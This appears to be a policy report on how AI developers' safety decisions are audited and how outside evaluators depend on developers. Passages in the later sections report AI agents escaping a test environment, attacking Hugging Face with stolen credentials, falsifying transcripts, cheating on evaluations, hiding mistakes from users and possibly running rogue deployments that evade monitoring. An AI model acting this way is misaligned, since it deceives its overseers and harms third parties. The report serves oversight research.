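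Schuett makes a similar point about safety policies. At the time, several developers had promised to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who assess the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. An internal auditor could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the company was following its policy or only going through the formalities.

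The board would benefit as well. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. He mentions OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 after reportedly concluding that he had withheld important information. Altman soon returned. Schuett admits it's hard to know whether internal audit would have changed anything, but the episode shows how much can depend on what directors know.

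Employees could also take concerns to internal audit. An engineer whose manager has threatened to fire them could speak to someone outside that manager's control without sending secrets out of the company.

Schuett acknowledges three limits of internal audit. First, it slows developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he guesses that internal audit could have delayed the release by further weeks or months, though he thinks this would have been good for society and perhaps for OpenAI. Second, senior managers can find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he wants outside auditors as well. Third, the results depend on the auditors, few of whom know both auditing and advanced AI.

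The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, and much of it is correlational. Studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But a well-run company may be more likely to pay for good auditors and less likely to suffer fraud, so internal audit may explain only part of the association.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would happen about once every three releases. Findings about a particular model would go out of date fastest, as people discover new ways to get past its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls would last longer, and findings about who may overrule whom would last longest. An auditor with a small budget might therefore learn more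 of lasting value from tracing what happened to last month's alarms than from testing the agent again.

Gomez and colleagues compared an in-house audit team with an outside firm doing the same job. In-house staff expose fewer secrets but raise more doubts about independence. They favour a mix in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see.

### Who can stop a release?

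OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice of its second-line group, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group is made up of company leaders and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that an OpenAI employee chaired the group and that its leaders served one-year terms. Rotation may bring in fresh judgment, but leaders with one-year terms know that they will soon need another job in the same company.

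The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (September 2024) that the committee has the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. The directors can use that authority only if they learn of a problem in time. If their information comes only from the leaders who approved the launch, they face the problem that the IIA designed internal audit to fix. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Employees can report suspected violations of the Preparedness Framework under the company's policy on raising concerns.

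Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least in the versions in force during 2025, gave the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on deployment. The two had to share their decision with the board before going ahead. The board answers partly to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some directors. Staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which created a risk of self-review because an employee might want to report a decision the officer had made.

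Anthropic has since revised both the policy and the reporting rules. In March 2026 it posted a new policy on non-compliance and retaliation, which adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route may matter a good deal, because an engineer who notices something odd in the logs often won't know whether it breaks a rule.

The pause commitment has also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In version 3.1, from 2026, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. An internal auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to pause, but if the company only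 reserves the freedom to pause, the auditor can at most ask whether managers thought carefully before deciding not to.

Under the February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, if a model reaches a capability level that the framework treats as dangerous, an internal governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release. The framework names several such bodies, including the Responsibility and Safety Council, which Schuett described in 2024 as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles for AI. The board of Alphabet, the parent company, sits above these bodies, and its directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing.

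At all three companies, executives or councils of employees make the ordinary release decision. The companies differ mostly in how much the board must be told about it, and when.

### What insiders know and what they stand to lose

An insider can watch a system all the time. Outside evaluators usually see a model for a few weeks before its release or after an incident, and by then the developer's engineers may have used it on the company's own code for months. Gomez and colleagues note that this internal use falls largely outside current external checks. A monitoring team can also act at once. If the coding agent starts sending files to an unknown server, an employee on call can cut its access, while an auditor would learn of it later.

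Knowledge of the system matters as much as speed. An employee may know that one server's logs have been incomplete since a software update, or that the team retrained the monitor after an embarrassing failure. Outsiders rarely know enough to ask about such things, and when they do find them, it is often because an employee told them where to look.

Insiders depend on the company for much of their wealth and income. Suppose a safety researcher has $1 million of shares in the developer and will receive another $1 million over the next three years if they stay. If reporting a problem delays a release and lowers the share price by 2%, the researcher loses $40,000 across both sets of shares. If it also raises their chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, and dismissal forfeits the shares they have yet to receive, the expected loss is a further $100,000, before counting salary. On these invented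 but plausible figures, requiring the board's consent to dismiss safety staff would relieve more of the pressure on them than banning them from trading shares, because the ban would not reduce the larger loss, which comes from the risk of dismissal.

Some employees have accepted a financial loss to escape this pressure. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, gave up equity when he left so that he could criticise the company.

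Managers also control the computing power that safety work needs. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20% of the company's computing power. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in 2024, he said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An internal team that can't run its tests will find fewer problems, even if no manager tells it to keep quiet.

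Senior safety staff don't control their own positions either. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning in July 2024, as CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported. His successor left the role less than a year later, saying he wanted to get back to building things. These moves show that executives could decide who led the company's work on catastrophic risk and for how long. They don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for a safety finding, and the company said Madry would still work on safety.

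Deadlines put pressure on everyone, even people nobody has threatened. If a monitoring team finds an odd result two days before a launch, it can investigate properly and delay several hundred colleagues, or it can write "to be followed up". An internal auditor who reports to the board is freer to investigate properly, though Schuett expects companies to pressure auditors to hurry too.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

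Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the dismissed researchers had helped investigate the attack.

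Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

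KJZZ reports a similar account from Balesni, who says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers say he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang has said that OpenAI pushed out others before them "under suspicious circumstances" and that remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns.

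OpenAI rejects this account. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

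Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and that it gave a reason involving sensitive information. By 9 October, OpenAI had not said publicly what the information was, who received it or which rule the researchers broke. The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still pass on something the company had not cleared, and a company could enforce a vague rule more strictly against someone who had become a nuisance. Thezvi, who is openly sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons to stay silent. Internal auditors who reported to the board could read the evidence without publishing it and compare the three cases with how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

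The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from outside evaluators. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to bring evaluators inside the company. On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks (CNBC, 2026).

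Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals may already have made outside checks harder. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An evaluator who arrives in November may have the same access to documents as METR had in August but find that employees answer only what they are asked.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes most safety researchers and monitoring staff, but it excludes an engineer in another department who sees something alarming.

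A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. The Act limits catastrophic risks to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The same protection covers reports that the developer has broken the Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Suppose managers quietly raise the coding agent's alarm threshold before a launch. A member of the monitoring team might struggle to show a danger on that scale, but would have a stronger case if the published framework had promised the lower threshold.

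Who receives a report also matters. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This gives the board some information that executives haven't selected, even at a company with no internal audit.

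If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, because a company can usually find some policy breach in the record of anyone who handles sensitive material every day.

SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. So if OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, SB 53 would probably not help him, even if everything he said was true. If his warnings to managers about monitoring contributed to the dismissal, he might have a claim, provided that California law covers his employment and the warnings met SB 53's test. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, but it too mainly concerns reports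 made inside the company or to public authorities.

Employees who work with an evaluator therefore depend heavily on the company's rules about what they may share. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state those rules clearly, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

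## What do outside evaluators depend on the developer for?

A developer decides what outside evaluators may examine, for how long and with what equipment, and often what they may publish, though it can't dismiss their staff or decide their promotions. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in these evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator who hopes to examine the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

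Suppose the company that built the coding agent invites an outside evaluator to test whether the agent would bypass its restrictions and whether the monitor would detect it. Even if nobody lies, the developer makes choices at every stage that can change the result.

### Selection and contract

The developer chooses who does the testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared the practices of eight companies in late 2025. It listed nine outside organisations that tested OpenAI's GPT-5, most of them specialists in particular risks such as biological weapons, hacking or deception. Specialists mostly find the kinds of problem they look for. If the coding agent's developer invites biologists and hackers but nobody who studies monitoring, the evaluators' reports won't cover the monitor, even if every evaluator is honest and strict. Google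 DeepMind didn't name its outside testers, so readers couldn't judge their expertise or their ties to the company.

The contract then determines who controls the findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. One excerpt defines confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs, anything the evaluator creates by using them, and the terms of the agreement. A finding about an unreleased model is therefore OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the evaluator makes it. The evaluator may use its work in non-commercial research, but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

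These restrictions loosen once a model is public. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators can then publish without OpenAI's approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model. By then, customers are already using the model. The public version also has safeguards, so evaluators can't repeat tests that required a version without them.

### Scope and model version

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an outside assessment can check the developer's own tests and reasoning, test the model using the assessor's own methods, or add expertise and staff to the developer's internal work. A company can truthfully say in all three cases that outside experts took part, but in the third case the experts are helping the developer check itself.

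OpenAI used the first approach in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. It wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results. It adopted some of their suggestions and published which ones, along with its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers can judge how seriously it took the advice. But as the Forum acknowledges, a review of methods can't catch mistakes made while running the tests.

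Scope also determines which systems the evaluator sees. The developer might offer the version of the coding agent that it sells to customers, while its own engineers use one with much broader permissions. A good result for the customer version could be accurate but provide little evidence about the internal one. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor judges one part correctly and readers wrongly take the result to describe the whole company.

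Even when evaluators are given the right system, the developer may change it before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI may well have been right, but the public had only OpenAI's word that the released model's safeguards worked.

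Some changes to the model are accidental. Brundage and colleagues report that companies have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, or switched to weaker versions when their computers were overloaded, without telling the evaluator. Testing a weaker version could make the coding agent look less able to escape its restrictions than it is.

### Time, tools and computing credits

Developers often give evaluators very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an association of evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also evaluates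 models, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

A short test is particularly likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose the coding agent tries to switch off its logging in one of every 1,000 runs. An evaluator with time for 300 runs has about a 26% chance of seeing an attempt, while one with time for 3,000 has about a 95% chance. If the developer's engineers run the agent 100,000 times a month, it will try about 100 times. The evaluator with time for only 300 runs would probably report, truthfully, that it saw no attempts.

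The computing power a developer grants an evaluator can also affect the results. In one set of AISI hacking tests, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this result and advises evaluators to describe such scores as lower bounds. A developer that grants a small budget can therefore get a reassuringly low score that an attacker with a larger budget could exceed.

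The result also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI shares advice with evaluators on getting the best performance from its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. This advice should help evaluators find abilities they would otherwise miss, but evaluators who rely on it alone will test the model only in the ways its developer thought of.

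OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and that this compensation never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, takes no payment for assessing risks but accepts free access and computing credits. METR has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by NPR, that these arrangements encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

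### Interviews, fact-checking and publication

The evaluator of the coding agent may also want to interview the people who handle alarms, but the developer decides whom to make available. A head of security may describe the official procedure accurately but not know that the night shift ignores one type of alarm. Staff interviews were still rare at the end of 2025, when Brundage and colleagues knew of only one in the deepest evaluations by non-profits.

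The developer usually checks the evaluator's draft for mistakes. This can bias the report even if every correction is right, because the developer has more reason to point out mistakes that make it look bad. Suppose a draft contains five mistakes that are too harsh on the developer and five that are too lenient. If the developer corrects four of the harsh ones and overlooks the lenient ones, the final report has fewer mistakes than the draft but leans in the developer's favour.

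Evaluators can at least show readers what changed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) had done the same in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had read the unredacted report, so it could also comment on what Anthropic withheld from the public.

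Developers vary in how much they control the publication of outside tests. At the time of the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI had the final say over what it wrote about outside tests in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models. Google DeepMind's outside testers chose their own methods but gave their data to the company, whose experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said evaluators could publish without its approval after a model's release.

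### Why developers want control

OpenAI says it approves publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum also cites security. It wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to prove that they can protect it before they get it. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it without the developer's safeguards. A detailed description of how the monitor works could help an attacker avoid it. Privacy law may also prevent developers from sharing certain data, and export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see.

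These reasons justify some of the developer's control, but not all of it. A developer can protect trade secrets by removing technical details, without having a veto over the evaluator's conclusions. Security can be a reason to ask evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but not to give them only four days. The developer can correct factual errors by responding to a draft, without having the power to block publication. Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate but think it explains only part of what is missing from public reports.

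Evaluators have a practical reason to accept strict terms. Most developers can refuse an evaluation, so an evaluator who insists on full editorial freedom may get no access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this.

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on its own independence. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the review would only look for confidential material, and said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation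 as "robust formal oversight".

METR defended the arrangement as a way to develop outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. It also thought it reasonable for developers to check that a report didn't accidentally reveal their secrets. The informal understanding seems to have worked in this case, but METR had found nothing that would have forced OpenAI to stop a release, so we don't know whether the understanding would have worked if METR had found such a problem.

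METR also depended on OpenAI for some of its evidence. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond its rivals', based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

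METR was somewhat reassured by the incidents of misbehaviour that OpenAI had shared, reasoning that a company able to detect these would probably notice worse ones. This inference is reasonable, but METR could only consider incidents that OpenAI had detected and disclosed. METR acknowledged that an ordinary evaluation before release can't show whether models are learning to evade the company's monitoring, because finding this out requires deep access to internal systems.

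### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, which is that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

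METR published a conclusion that was uncomfortable for all four companies. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, explains that METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said the companies had no editorial control.

The Frontier Risk Report also states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what is important, but they don't have to rely only on the companies' judgment. Covering four developers probably helped too, because METR could publish a finding about the industry without singling out the company that had supplied the most damaging evidence. But all four had volunteered, and the exercise provides no evidence about developers that didn't take part.

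### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an outside team examined the records while OpenAI was still investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of this work in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

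OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI's own report drew on the investigation, but METR didn't see that report in advance or check its claims, so the report and the investigation don't independently confirm each other.

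The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The transcripts were extremely long, and each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day to finish them all in their six days on site. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR described as "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

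Extra visits to OpenAI improved METR's findings. METR had planned to spend two days there, but after it told the company about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators learned only on the third visit that a recurring term in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name. OpenAI deserves credit for giving them more time, but it could have refused.

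OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR again stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the removals METR noted in it.

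Unlike in June, METR changed its emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though it stood by its conclusions. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgment during drafting, editing and redaction. This worry is a form of dependence, even if METR was right that a gentler report would lead to more investigations. It would remain even if OpenAI paid METR nothing and gave up its right to redact.

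Six days was enough to establish much of what had happened, but not why it had happened. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether a particular training run taught the agents to misbehave. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Non-profits, firms, governments and rivals

The three cases all involve a non-profit that declines fees. Other kinds of outside checker have different weaknesses.

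| Checker | What it needs from the developer | Other pressures on it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit, such as METR | Models, records and often computing credits | Donors, and the wish to be invited back |
| Commercial firm, such as Accenture | The same access, plus fees | Other business with the same client |
| Government institute, such as AISI | Voluntary access to unreleased models | Ministers and government budgets |
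| Competitor | Permission to test, and access beyond the public product | Rivalry, and fear of retaliation |

A commercial firm can hire more people than most non-profits, but it has more to lose by offending a client. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to place evaluators from Accenture inside the company. NPR notes that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. An investor's in-house team can have a similar conflict of interest. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was one of the nine outside testers of GPT-5.

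Government institutes don't need the developer's money. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees. AISI and its smaller US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But they too can lack the access they need, as the GPT-5.5 case shows, and companies don't have to follow their advice.

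Government evaluators are also subject to political control. Transformer relays a report that the US Commerce Department chose a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to lead CAISI, then reversed the decision as he was starting the job. The report doesn't show that politics altered any test result.

Competitors have the expertise and computing power that other outsiders often lack. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for safety problems. Neither relied on the other for fees, and each had a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But a company that publishes a harsh report on a rival can expect one in return, and both would suffer if the public lost confidence in AI. Developers are also unlikely to show a competitor their training methods or internal logs. Tests between rivals are therefore better for finding faults in a model's behaviour than for checking whether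 a company follows its own safety policy.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

An auditor's report is more useful if readers know how much of it relies on developer claims that the auditor hasn't checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. A higher level means the auditor has checked more for itself, so a very bad report could still have a very high level.

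| Level | What the auditor sees | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, through an interface that can switch off some safeguards, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company says about its training, practices and other systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems and some of their internal workings over several months, with test logs, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
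| AAL-3, high | Every model in full, its training data, and continuing access to decisions and relevant internal communications over several years | That the monitoring tools and computer hardware are sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks |

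An AAL-1 auditor might test the coding agent for three weeks and report that it made no serious attempt to escape. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests, trace how staff handled past alarms, and confirm that the agent it tested was the one in use. An AAL-3 auditor could also look for other agents that the developer hadn't mentioned. At AAL-4, the auditor would expect the developer to be hiding something and try to prove it.

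Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

In January 2026, they judged that the best current practice reached AAL-1, and named METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report as one of the first examples. Several METR employees are among their co-authors, so this was partly METR's assessment of its own work, although the rating was not flattering. Two larger METR investigations later in 2026 had some features of AAL-2 but were not close to AAL-3. The Frontier Risk Report looked at how companies used their agents internally, but it covered a single month. The Hugging Face team worked from raw transcripts, but it had six days on site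 and a scope that OpenAI had chosen.

AAL-3 isn't yet feasible, partly because an auditor would have to confirm that the developer has no undisclosed AI systems. One way to check is compute accounting, which compares the work a developer's computers could have done with the work its records account for. If the records account for 97% of the total, the other 3% might be idle machines or a secret training run. At a large developer, 3% could be enough to train a dangerous model, and the methods for tracing it are still immature.

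The auditor would also need full access to the company's most valuable models without creating a new way for someone to steal them. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure computing environments that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Staffing is another problem, since only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of evaluation. And AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay, but the industry has no established arrangement for that.

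AAL-4 is harder still, because the auditor can't assume that the developer's logs or even its chips are genuine. The auditor would need hardware that can prove which programs it has run, and would have to take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams would need to reach their conclusions without sharing tools or sources. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

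## What did the evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 gain and give up?

An auditor needs access to a developer's training records, its internal decisions and people who can explain them to confirm what the developer did over several months. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of this access to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company. These evaluators learned things they could not have learned from any test of a public model. In return, they accepted limits on what they could publish and sometimes on whom they could talk to, though the limits varied considerably between arrangements.

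### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

A test of a finished model means very little if the model learned during training to behave well when tested. An evaluator with access to training can look for the problem where it starts by checking which behaviour earned rewards and comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, shows how much depends on internal records. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

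- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into attempting it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

An outsider with only the finished model could examine the claim about strong tests and perhaps part of the claim about reasoning. They would need OpenAI's logs to examine the claim about internal use, and the training data to examine the claim about incentives.

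According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions for its later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. An evaluator given access to the model only after training might never have seen those instructions.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposing to bring outside evaluators into the laboratories. Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. Sam Altman replied the same day, promising that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

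The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the findings. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, the main difficulty is that judging a risk may require information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property. Both companies had sought significant control over publication, although Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

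### Four sets of terms

OpenAI had already tried a small version from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside the company. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has verified the fixes. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

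These precautions seem reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that stores several developers' secrets would be an attractive target.

On 12 August, METR began a study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic announced a longer-term role for METR on 15 October, while the study was still under way. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the study and the role as separate in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

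The October announcement set out three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights, and their access is close to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October. SecureBio was in the lowest tier and reviewed what Anthropic had reported about chemical and biological weapons. If an evaluator in the lowest tier publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic withheld approval.

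OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises. Apollo will examine the four claims above. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR also has a preliminary agreement to assess the monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

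| | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | METR's embedded role at Anthropic | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One from each organisation | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Six | Six from Apollo |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October | Announced 15 October as a continuing role | Four months for Apollo |
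| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, code and monitoring systems, depending on the task |
| Choice of interviewees | Only some technical staff were available | METR asked, and Anthropic could refuse requests | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | OpenAI approves people in advance, and Apollo can ask for others |
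| Payment | METR takes no fees | No fee, but free use of models | METR takes no fees | OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors money or free use of models |
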